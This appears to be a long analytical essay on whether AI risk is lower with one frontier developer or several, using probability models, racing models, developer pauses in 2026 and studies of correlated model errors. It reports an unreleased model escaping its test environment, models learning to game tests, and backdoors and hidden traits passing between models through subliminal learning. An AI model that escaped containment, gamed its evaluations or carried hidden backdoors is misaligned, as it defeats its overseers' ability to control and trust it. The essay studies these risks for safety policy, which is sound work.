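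Whether six would be better than two depends on whether different rivals notice different faults. If each of five rivals has a separate 50% chance of noticing a fault, only one fault in 32 gets past them all, and the expected number of failures falls to about 0.02. But suppose instead that half of all faults are obvious to any competent rival and the other half are invisible to everyone. The extra rivals then find nothing new, and the expected number rises to 0.3. So preferring two to six makes sense if rivals tend to notice the same faults, or if a more crowded race makes each system riskier. I.e. the case for a small number needs more than the idea of an outside check. (The fuller model in the section on conditions includes racing, shared faults and containment.)

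A pause would also be easier to keep with fewer developers. If each has an independent 10% chance of breaking it, the pause fails 19% of the time with two developers and 47% of the time with six.

Security may be another reason to have only a few developers. In the discussion under Davidson and Hadshar's note, one critic argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. A defender of the note replied that each project needs only enough security for the risk it poses, and expected that the US government could protect two to five projects to a very high standard. If the government could protect five projects this well but not fifteen, that would be a good reason to have no more than five.

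Even with only two developers, one close rival may be enough to cause a race. A developer can wait if nobody is behind it, but not if a rival is three weeks behind, and four more rivals may hardly change its behavior. Most of the freedom to wait would then disappear in the move from one developer to two. Anthropic and OpenAI were level at the front in November 2026, so neither had an obvious lead that would let it slow down.

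It may also be hard to keep the number of projects at two. Forethought expects rising training costs to reduce the number, though not necessarily to one. If the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, a second project can take half the revenue and still cover its costs. Likewise, revenue of more than six times the cost could support six projects. A government that wanted exactly two would have to keep others out, which would require much of the control needed to enforce a monopoly.

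### One body to train, many companies to sell

Forethought describes a single project that might do only the pre-training (the stage that produces the base model) and the safety testing, while many companies would fine-tune and sell its models. The project would have to share models nearly as good as its best.

A comment under the note gives a fuller version and calls the central body a "Pre-Training Project". This body would assess its models for catastrophic risks and do further training only where its own work required it, such as making AI agents to help with its research. More than five companies would build the products and check that each was safe for its use. The rules would forbid the project from doing anything else, so it could not charge monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying. According to the comment, someone still needs to work out whether these limits would hold.

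The limits are mainly meant to prevent concentration of power. They could also help with misalignment, because only one Western body could increase the effective computing power used in pre-training (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). Developer polarity would be one at the stage where racing is most dangerous, although China would still be a rival. System polarity would also be close to one.

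Suppose the shared base model has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that survives all later training, and each of six companies has a 1% chance of adding another. The chance of at least one misaligned product is about 11%. If six developers each trained a separate base model with the same risks, it would be about 31%. But the shared base also brings a 5% chance that all six products are misaligned at once, leaving no aligned system to help. That would practically never happen with six developers whose failures were independent. Sharing a base model should therefore appeal to people who, like Scher, doubt that aligned AIs could stop a misaligned one, and much less to people who are counting on them to do so.

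Testing only the base model would also miss any faults that fine-tuning introduces. The project would evaluate which fine-tuning techniques were safe, but somebody would have to check what the companies did. Scher finds it "kinda crazy" that AI companies sometimes let outsiders test a model and then change it before release in ways nobody can verify. He suggests cryptographic records showing which version the testers examined and how the company altered it afterwards, and a Pre-Training Project would need something similar.

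I think the more serious objection is that a misaligned AI agent inside the project could tamper with the next base model, or with its safety tests, before any company received a copy. The project would keep the most capable models for itself and use AI agents to help build their successors. Banning it from sales and politics would not prevent such tampering, and no other Western developer would have an equally capable model to help look for it.

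Forethought also mentions a rule that would keep several developers in business but might make their systems more alike. The leading project would have to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. This would stop the leader from getting too far ahead, but rivals that built on the purchased weights could inherit any flaws in them.

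### Many developers, one body to say yes

In the opposite arrangement, several developers do the training but need a central body's permission. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that developers might need this approval before training a significantly more capable AI. When a commenter asked what regulation they had in mind, Hadshar said she had not thought much about it. Her quick list included computing thresholds, required evaluations, transparency, security standards, and perhaps licensing above some level of risk.

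Under this arrangement, developer polarity and system polarity could stay high, because each company would still train its own base model. The body would control the number of draws and the time between them. It could refuse a new run until the developer had explained a strange result in the last one. It could also let one company go first and make the others wait for the results. Companies would have less reason to hurry if finishing early did not entitle them to start the next run.

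Another commenter liked Bengio's proposal for a coalition that would coordinate the development of several AGIs, for instance by training them at the same time on separate clusters. This would keep any one member from getting ahead, but developers could not learn from one system before building the next.

Scher would call such licensing centralization and thinks it would probably go badly. Davidson uses "centralization" only for a single project, because that is what would concentrate power. He expects the best versions of a world with several projects to include rules like these, and thinks such a world is importantly different from one where a single project has sole control of the technology.

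Whether the rules would work matters more than the choice of word. A regulator that could limit the number of draws would provide much of what Scher wants from a single project, while still letting companies look for faults in each other's systems. Commenting on a different plan to slow AI development, Scher wrote that almost any such plan seemed to reduce risk substantially, and that most of the challenge was finding an authority with the political will to carry it out. So he and Davidson seem to disagree more about whether governments would regulate well than about whether good regulation would help.

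Even a determined regulator might not understand what it was approving. One commenter pointed out that if researchers in a merged project saw early signs of scheming, the project could stop and study them before going further. The commenter thought this would be much harder for an oversight body, especially if most of the technical talent stayed with the companies. A regulator that could not judge the evidence might approve dangerous runs because they looked normal, or delay safe and dangerous runs alike.

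### Good and bad versions

Davidson and Hadshar tentatively argue against a merger, but they are more confident that the question is hard. Their strongest claim is that nobody should be very confident a merger would be good. They would rather improve whichever arrangement the world ends up with.

A single project could be an accountable organization with thorough checks on its power, or a monopoly run by a few people with great influence in government. Several projects could face rules that reliably prevent dangerous outcomes, or rules that waste safety staff's time and prevent nothing. Davidson and Hadshar think these differences are much larger than the difference between one project and several. They also expect the good versions to be correlated, because both depend on the US government doing a good job, whether it manages one project or regulates several.

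They doubt that a merger would much reduce the risk of AI takeover, partly because of China. Combining the companies' computing power might lengthen the US lead, but China might respond by merging its own projects, which could leave the lead unchanged or even shrink it.

One commenter gave a practical reason to focus on how projects work. The president and a few close advisers would probably decide whether to merge the projects, but people lower down would decide how the merged project operated, and those people would be easier to reach and more likely to engage with arguments.

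This is sensible advice about where to put effort, but it does not show that the number of projects is unimportant. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5% with a good single project and 25% with a bad one, and 10% with several projects done well and 30% with several done badly. Quality changes the chance by 20 percentage points and the number by only five, but five points would still be worth a great deal of effort. The number might also affect how dangerous the bad version is, since a poorly chosen leader could ruin a single project, whereas one or two of several companies might be careful even under a poor regulator.

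Another commenter objected that the note's conclusion depends on a low estimate of takeover risk, because which humans control an AI matters only if humans control it at all. One reply was that even a much higher estimate would not settle the question, since a merger might worsen the race with China.

### If nobody can align a superintelligence

The same commenter thought that if AI takeover was likely, or if the gap between human-level and superhuman AI was small, the number of projects close behind the leader would hardly matter, and only the quality of the first project to get there would count.

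Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI go further. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. They think even a careful first developer would fail, because nobody knows how to build a superintelligence safely. On this view, the number of developers affects only when the catastrophe happens.

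The formula for repeated draws, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, shows when the number of draws matters, if draws are independent and nobody can stop a misaligned system. Making five draws instead of one adds about four percentage points to the chance of catastrophe if each draw has a 1% risk, more than 50 points if the risk is about a third, and only one point if it is 99%. So, at least in absolute terms, the number of draws matters most to people who think alignment is hard but possible.

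Few people can be certain that alignment is impossible. Someone who is 90% sure that every developer would fail still has to consider the other 10%. If the number of developers makes no difference when all of them would fail, it makes sense to choose the number that works best when success is possible.

A later date could also matter a great deal, because researchers might solve alignment in the extra time. But it is unclear which arrangement would provide that time. One commenter under Davidson and Hadshar's note thought centralization would slow progress massively, while another guessed that it would speed it up.

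Even people who want a halt because they think alignment is hopeless with current methods have a reason to care how many projects there are. One participant in the same discussion said that a single project is potentially much easier to stop than many, because fewer people need to be convinced that a pause is a good idea. The participant added that several projects might be just as easy to stop if the government already regulated them heavily.

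## Whether a lone developer would spend its lead on safety

A single project may be easier to stop than several, but that helps only if someone wants to stop it. People who prefer one careful developer expect it to use its lead to work on safety. If it wouldn't, then merging developers makes no individual system safer, and the case for one developer depends on tighter security and fewer chances for someone to build a misaligned system.

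### From a lead to a safer system

Suppose tests of a new model turn up something strange, and finding the cause would take six weeks. If the nearest rival is three weeks behind, a developer that investigates will be in second place by the time it finishes, and may lose customers, investors and staff. With a seven-month lead, it would give up six weeks of revenue but stay in front. A developer with a longer lead therefore loses less by taking the same precaution. The longer lead lowers the risk of alignment failure only if the developer chooses to wait and the extra work makes the model safer.

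Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about alignment from such weak models. He thinks they can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

A developer can use each month of its lead only once. If it has a seven-month lead and expects to build five more generations of models before superintelligence, it can spend about six weeks of that lead on each generation, unless it rebuilds the lead along the way. This is why Forethought and MacAskill can both favor going faster early on so that a developer can go slower later.

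Davidson and Hadshar add that a bigger lead is more likely to reduce racing if the winner takes most of the rewards, the developers behave rationally, and they judge the lead correctly. Developers could easily misjudge the lead, since they do not see their rivals' best unreleased models. A developer that wrongly believed a rival was close behind would hurry as much as if it were true.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team's enmity e runs from 0, if it doesn't care who wins, to 1, if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When no team knows anyone's capability,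 including its own, and every team responds as well as it can to the others, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With µ and e both equal to 1, this is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. More teams also increase the risk when everyone knows everyone's capability. But if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five.

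In the model, the only drawback of taking precautions is falling behind rivals, so a team with no rivals would take every precaution and never cause a disaster. Because this result follows directly from the model's assumptions, it isn't evidence that a real lone developer would be careful. In reality, delay also costs money and makes people impatient, even when nobody is racing.

### What developers did in 2026

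Anthropic has put something close to this mechanism in writing. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) commits Anthropic to delaying development if it has a model that could double the pace of AI progress and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has "a significant lead". Anthropic also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse.

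Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to making its own models acceptably safe whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment because, if one careful company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, takes significant responsibility for the change. He points out that Anthropic could always have revised its commitments, although many people thought it had bound itself to pause.

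GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes another reason for the change. Under the old rules, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. A lone developer that had promised to stop when it found danger would have some of the same incentive, though it would lose less by stopping.

The promise about leads would not have required Anthropic to wait in November 2026, when OpenAI was level with it. But Anthropic (2026) had clarified in April that it could still pause when the policy did not require it to, and both companies slowed some of their work.

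OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September, chief executive Sam Altman talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Later that month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after further incidents. It has since said that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards (The Free Press Journal, *ChatGPT Turns 4*). At the end of November, it was still unclear whether the September pause had ended (Webtekno, *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*).

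Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model from November to January and says it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable.

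Close competition therefore doesn't rule out caution. At the pace Epoch AI measured, a six-week delay equals about 1.6 points on its index, twice the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in August. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delays may have been a smaller sacrifice than this suggests, because the companies kept releasing products. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training starts. It still concludes that Anthropic delayed something, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock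 market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that Claude might go through six more generations between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Waiting 14 days at each generation would add only 12 weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would add 12 to 18 months.

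The closest example of a developer with a comfortable lead is Anthropic earlier in the year. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. If so, a developer that had room to delay did so. But this is Anthropic's own account, published months later, and a company can withhold a model from customers and still use it to build the next one.

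We can't tell from this evidence how long either company would have waited without rivals. OpenAI paused after visible trouble, which might have made a lone developer stop too. A lone developer might have stopped for longer, or felt less pressure to stop because its customers had no competitor to move to.

Amodei's proposals are slight evidence on this question. He wants every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators (outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees), companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, but the other two need coordination because one company can't slow the field by itself.

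Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for a slower one. A natural reading of his call is that Anthropic would slow down more if its rivals did. But a leader could want a slower race either for safety or to protect its position, and a company with no rivals would have only the safety motive.

### Why the time might go unused

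A lone developer would still have reasons to keep developing AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. Only the first reason depends on having rivals, so a lone Anthropic with his views would probably slow down but not stop. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi asks Amodei whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone joined it, and presumes he would say no. Amodei's answer would be some of the best available evidence about what a lone developer would do.

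A merged Western project would also still face China, though with a lead of about seven months instead of a few weeks or nothing, if Epoch AI's average still held after the merger. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. A project that shared his view would therefore keep some of its lead in reserve.

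Politics could further reduce how much of its lead a lone developer spends on safety. Forethought warns that if a government merges its developers partly to beat China, it may find it harder to slow down at the crucial time, even with a bigger lead. Leaders who had justified the project as a way to win would have to explain why it was pausing. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's first call for a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. These reactions suggest that a national project would probably get little credit for waiting.

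Teams inside the project might also compete. Each would want computing power and the prestige of the next big result, and might resent a delay caused by another team's work. This competition could weaken a rule like Anthropic's 14-day wait, which exempts safety research. Tech Trenches points out that the company decides for itself which work counts, so a team eager to use the new model would have a reason to describe its work as safety research.

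Finally, a lone developer would lose some of the outside pressure to be careful. Amodei says he asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and that after a few such messages those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. This can't happen if there is only one company to work for. Governments and the press could still push for caution, but they couldn't point to a competitor that was doing better. Zvi is less impressed by this kind of competition, because Anthropic's staying at the front also encourages others to race toward superintelligence.

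### How much riskier rivals make each system

The racing factor r is the number by which competition multiplies a developer's chance of an alignment failure. If that chance is p₁ without rivals, it is r × p₁ with them. In the first section's example, competition raised the chance from 10% to 15%, so r was 1.5.

Nobody seems to have measured r, and the pauses of 2026 can't be used to estimate it because there was no lone developer for comparison. The model by Armstrong and colleagues doesn't determine r either, since going from two teams to five multiplies the risk by 1.6 in the first example above and by about 0.4 in the second.

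We can at least see what r depends on. Suppose every h months of extra safety work halves the chance of failure, and a lone developer spends T months longer on each system than it would with rivals. Then

r = 2^(T/h)

If h is six months and the developer spends a seven-month lead on one dangerous system, r is about 2.2. If it spreads the same lead over five systems, r is about 1.2. A worldwide monopoly that spent an extra year on every system would raise r to 4. If safety work is slow, so that h is two years, spending all seven months on one system gives an r of about 1.2. If the lone developer spends none of its extra time on safety and also tests less carefully because no rival is pressing it, so that its risk rises by a quarter, r falls to 0.8.

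The halving times are invented, so the result is a range of reasonable guesses, from a little below 1 to about 4. A value between 1 and 2 seems most plausible for a Western project with China some months behind, because the project could spend only part of its lead and would have to divide that time among several systems. Someone who expected a worldwide monopoly run by people who wanted to wait could reasonably choose a higher value.

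The value of r also has an upper limit, because no probability can exceed 100%. Someone who thinks a careful lone developer has a 50% chance of failure can't put r above 2, and at 90% the limit is about 1.1. Racing can multiply the risk many times only if a developer with enough time would usually succeed.

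## Whether developers fail independently or together

Competition can make each developer more likely to fail, but the danger also depends on whether developers fail together. If one of five developers has a training method that goes wrong and the other four use different methods, four aligned systems may be left to help, but there may be none if all five use the same faulty method.

### The arithmetic

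If n developers each have a probability p of an alignment failure, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, as before. The chance that all of them fail is

pⁿ

If five developers each have a 10% chance of failing, and their failures are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one fails but a 0.001% chance, or 1 in 100,000, that all five do.

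Now suppose that part of each developer's risk comes from a cause that strikes every developer at once, such as a flaw in a method they all use. The common-cause share, β, is the size of that part as a fraction of p. The shared cause strikes with probability βp. When it doesn't, each developer can still fail on its own, with probability

q = (1 − β)p / (1 − βp)

which keeps each developer's total risk at p. The chance of at least one failure becomes

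1 − (1 − βp)(1 − q)ⁿ

and the chance that all fail becomes

βp + (1 − βp)qⁿ

If β is 0.5, the shared cause has a 5% chance of occurring, and q is about 5.3%. There is then a 27.5% chance that at least one developer fails and about a 5% chance that all five do.

| Common-cause share (β) | At least one of five fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 0.01 | 41% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 2% |
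| 0.5 | 27.5% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 18% | 8% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Every row averages half a failure per five developers. A higher β bunches the failures together, so more worlds have none and more have five. It therefore removes some of the added risk from extra draws, but also much of the benefit of diversity.

As β rises, the protection against all developers failing disappears much faster than the added risk that at least one fails. A β of only 0.01 makes it about a hundred times more likely that all five developers fail, and hardly changes the chance that at least one does. At 0.5, the chance of at least one failure is a third lower than with independent failures, while the chance that all fail is about 5,000 times higher. The model is crude, since a real cause might affect only three of the five developers, but using pⁿ as the chance that all fail still assumes that β is almost exactly zero.

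### Weakest links and best shots

Whether a higher β is good or bad depends on how one developer's success or failure affects everyone else. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two ways people's separate efforts can combine into a shared good. With a weakest-link good, everyone gets the smallest amount that anyone provides. If each landowner along a river maintains one stretch of the flood wall, the lowest stretch determines how safe the valley is. A best-shot good gives everyone the largest amount that anyone provides, as when several laboratories are looking for a vaccine and one success may be enough.

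AI safety is a weakest-link good if a single misaligned system can ruin everything, which is close to Scher's view. The chance of catastrophe is then in the middle column of the table, and a lone developer with a 10% risk is at least as safe as the five in every row. AI safety is a best-shot good if a single aligned system can protect everyone, which Davidson thought plausible. The chance of catastrophe is then in the right-hand column, and the five are at least as safe as the one. A higher β narrows the gap between one developer and five in both cases. So if people expect the five to fail together, their disagreement about whether aligned AIs could stop a misaligned one matters less to the choice between one developer and five.

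The type of good may also affect how much effort developers put into safety. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that people in their experiments free-rode least often on weakest-link goods and most often on best-shot ones. Developers who expected a rival's aligned AI to protect everyone might likewise do less safety work themselves, which would raise p. In the weakest-link case, each developer has a reason to keep up with the others but little reason to be much safer than the least careful one. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it dropped its commitment to make its own models safe whatever its competitors did.

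### Separately written programs

Engineers have long hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams each write their own version of a program without consulting each other, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority will very rarely be wrong.

The best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide whether radar signals justified launching an anti-missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work and required every program to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more.

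Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Given their individual failure rates, that would have happened on only about 126 tests if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found appeared in two or more programs. For instance, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in theory but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. The students came from two universities, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analyzed all appeared at both. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several mistakes that others had made. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them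 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are simply harder, so different people get them wrong in the same way. They also suggest that testing may catch the unusual faults and leave the common ones. The second suggestion is especially worrying for AI, because a fault causes an alignment failure only if it gets past the developer's checks. Developers may start with quite different faults, catch most of the unusual ones, and release systems with the faults that none of them thought to look for. β would then be higher for alignment failures than for faults in general.

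Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. The agents used models from several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and wrote in three programming languages. Of their 69 programs, 48 passed the initial tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed together 429 times, while about 115 would be expected if programs failed independently. Many programs, including some written by models from different companies, computed the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. However, the programs from OpenAI's agent, Codex, that passed the initial tests did not fail any of the later ones.

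Combining the programs still reduced failures. The average program failed 387 times, while a majority vote among three programs failed 131 times on average. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group of three failed 419 times. A majority vote fails only when at least two of the three programs fail together, so voting removed mistakes that only one of the three made and left the ones they shared.

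Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on a wider range of tasks, using 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the figure was below 30%. Using different models therefore gives more protection than using copies of one model, but less than half of what the simple formula predicts.

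### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models show a similar overlap when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

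After adjusting for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, but only by about seven percentage points on the larger leaderboard and two on the smaller. Models from different companies therefore still showed most of the overlap. More accurate models also had more mistakes in common, even when different companies had built them on different designs.

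Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. Goel and colleagues therefore use

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

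where chance agreement is what independent models of the same accuracy would show. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more capable the models, the more similar their mistakes.

In a separate experiment, Goel and colleagues had models mark other models' answers. The models gave higher marks to those that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. If developers use AIs to check their systems for dangerous faults, the checkers could therefore miss faults they share with those systems.

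Several studies in 2026 also found large overlaps in models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of quantities. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 estimates were worth only about 1.65 independent ones. Errors were not noticeably more alike within a model family than between families.

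But the overlap varies between pairs of models and kinds of task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' responses deviated from the desired ones on 62 tasks. Deviations had an average correlation of 0.90 among a group of weaker models, but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, the two best performers. The strongest models were the least alike, which is the opposite of what Kim, Goel and their colleagues found. A result from two models is weak evidence against a trend across hundreds of models, but it shows that two leading developers can produce systems with quite different weaknesses.

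*Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic model of markets for expert advice, divides AI errors into common and individual ones, much as β does. It assumes that progress removes individual errors faster, so the common share rises as AI improves. If the same is true of alignment, β will rise as p falls, but the chance that every developer fails could still fall. For example, if p fell from 10% to 4% while β rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the chance that all five developers fail would drop from 5% to 3.2%.

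### What developers have in common

Frontier developers train on much of the same public text and use similar methods to turn a base model into a product. If rewarding a model for passing tests teaches it to game the tests, this could happen at every company that trains this way. Sharing a successful alignment technique can also raise β, because a hidden flaw in it reaches everyone who adopts it.

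Many developers also use one model's outputs to train another, which is called distillation. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) found linked failures among 18 models from six families, and names shared data, distillation and alignment methods as possible reasons. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traced dependencies through papers, code and datasets. It found models that relied on others through several intermediate steps, and some links that the developers had not known about. A developer might, for example, use a public dataset without knowing that another company's model had filtered it.

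People who change jobs can carry their assumptions from one company to another. Contractors that write training tasks or run tests can pass on a mistake to several clients. One contractor worked for two of the developers that had incidents in 2026. Nobody seems to have measured how much either adds to β.

The largest common cause may be the difficulty of alignment itself. Suppose there is a 5% chance that current methods cannot align a very capable system, whoever uses them. If they cannot, neither careful work at one company nor its independence from the others would help. Yudkowsky and Soares hold an extreme version of this view, but a less extreme version is enough to make β large. If the methods usually work, a small chance that they fail for everyone can make up a large part of each developer's risk.

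### Hidden traits and shared base models

A flaw in a shared base model may be hard to detect. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, and train a "student" model on the rest. The student then becomes more likely to name cats as its favorite animal, even though a company that searched its training data would find no mention of them.

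Skills and hidden behaviors can also pass between models this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used text unrelated to counting to raise a student's accuracy at counting letters from about 27% to 60%. It also passed on backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular signal triggers. But when the student came from a different base model, its counting did not improve. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between the OLMo and Qwen model families.

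*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer between different base models, although it was usually much weaker than between models with the same base. When teacher and student started from the same small model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the favored animal than any student in the comparison group, and their chance of naming it typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two models started from different random weights and saw their training data in a different order, only 19% of students exceeded the whole comparison group, and the typical increase was less than one point. Rare exceptions included an increase of 61 points.

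Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they retrained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on, and that it usually weakened or vanished when they asked the student about animals under different instructions from those used in training. Tang and colleagues, however, produced the effect while retraining all the weights.

These results suggest that companies gain some independence by training their own base models. If most of the industry fine-tuned one base model, a hidden trait could spread from any company to all the others through innocent-looking data. It would spread much less easily between companies with separate base models. But traits may pass more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two other studies in which preferences passed between model families through written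 text, even after filtering. So a company that trains its model on the written answers of a rival's model may lose some of its independence.

### Wrong answers and misaligned goals

Most of this evidence concerns wrong answers and faulty programs. Nobody has measured whether different developers' AI systems will have misaligned goals at the same time. If failures are rare, β is roughly equal to the correlation between two developers' failures, but a figure such as 0.77 may not apply to misaligned goals. Forecasters can all be wrong because the same event surprised them, and models can all miss a question because it is hard. A model's goals depend more on what its developer rewarded during training, and different companies may reward different things.

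The best evidence that developers fail independently comes from *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), a study by participants in Anthropic's Fellows program and researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company. The team wrote more than 300,000 requests that forced a model to choose between two values. One was about whether an internet company should charge poor rural communities less than rich cities. Claude Opus 4 favored the lower price for the sake of fairness, while GPT-4.1 emphasized profit.

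Zhang and colleagues tested twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. At least two models differed meaningfully on more than 220,000 of the requests, and on more than 70,000 some models favored a value that others opposed. Claude models tended to put more weight on ethical responsibility, while OpenAI models tended to put more on efficiency. Models from the same company could also differ a good deal, so a single developer might be able to produce some of this variety.

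The study probably overstates how much models differ in everyday use, because Zhang and colleagues chose requests with no obvious right answer. They also drew the values from conversations with Claude and mainly used Claude models to score the responses. Every model refused more often than usual when requests suggested a danger to children.

Different values also don't guarantee that at least one system is aligned. Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules. On the requests where models disagreed most, all five broke the rules together 5 to 13 times as often as on other requests. Similarly, five misaligned AIs could have five different goals. They might get in each other's way, but people would still have no aligned system to turn to.

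Researchers may never be able to measure β directly. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments cannot show that separately written programs fail independently when failures are extremely rare, because nobody can run enough tests to see the failures coincide. Catastrophic alignment failures present the same difficulty, and letting them happen to collect data would be unacceptable. Researchers can count milder faults, such as cheating on tests or lying to users, and see whether the same ones appear in several companies' models. They would still have to assume that more dangerous faults follow the same pattern.

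For now, β could reasonably be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8 for companies that train their own base models. It would be near the low end if misaligned goals come mostly from each company's own training choices, and near the high end if they come from methods that every company uses or if each company's tests catch only the unusual faults.

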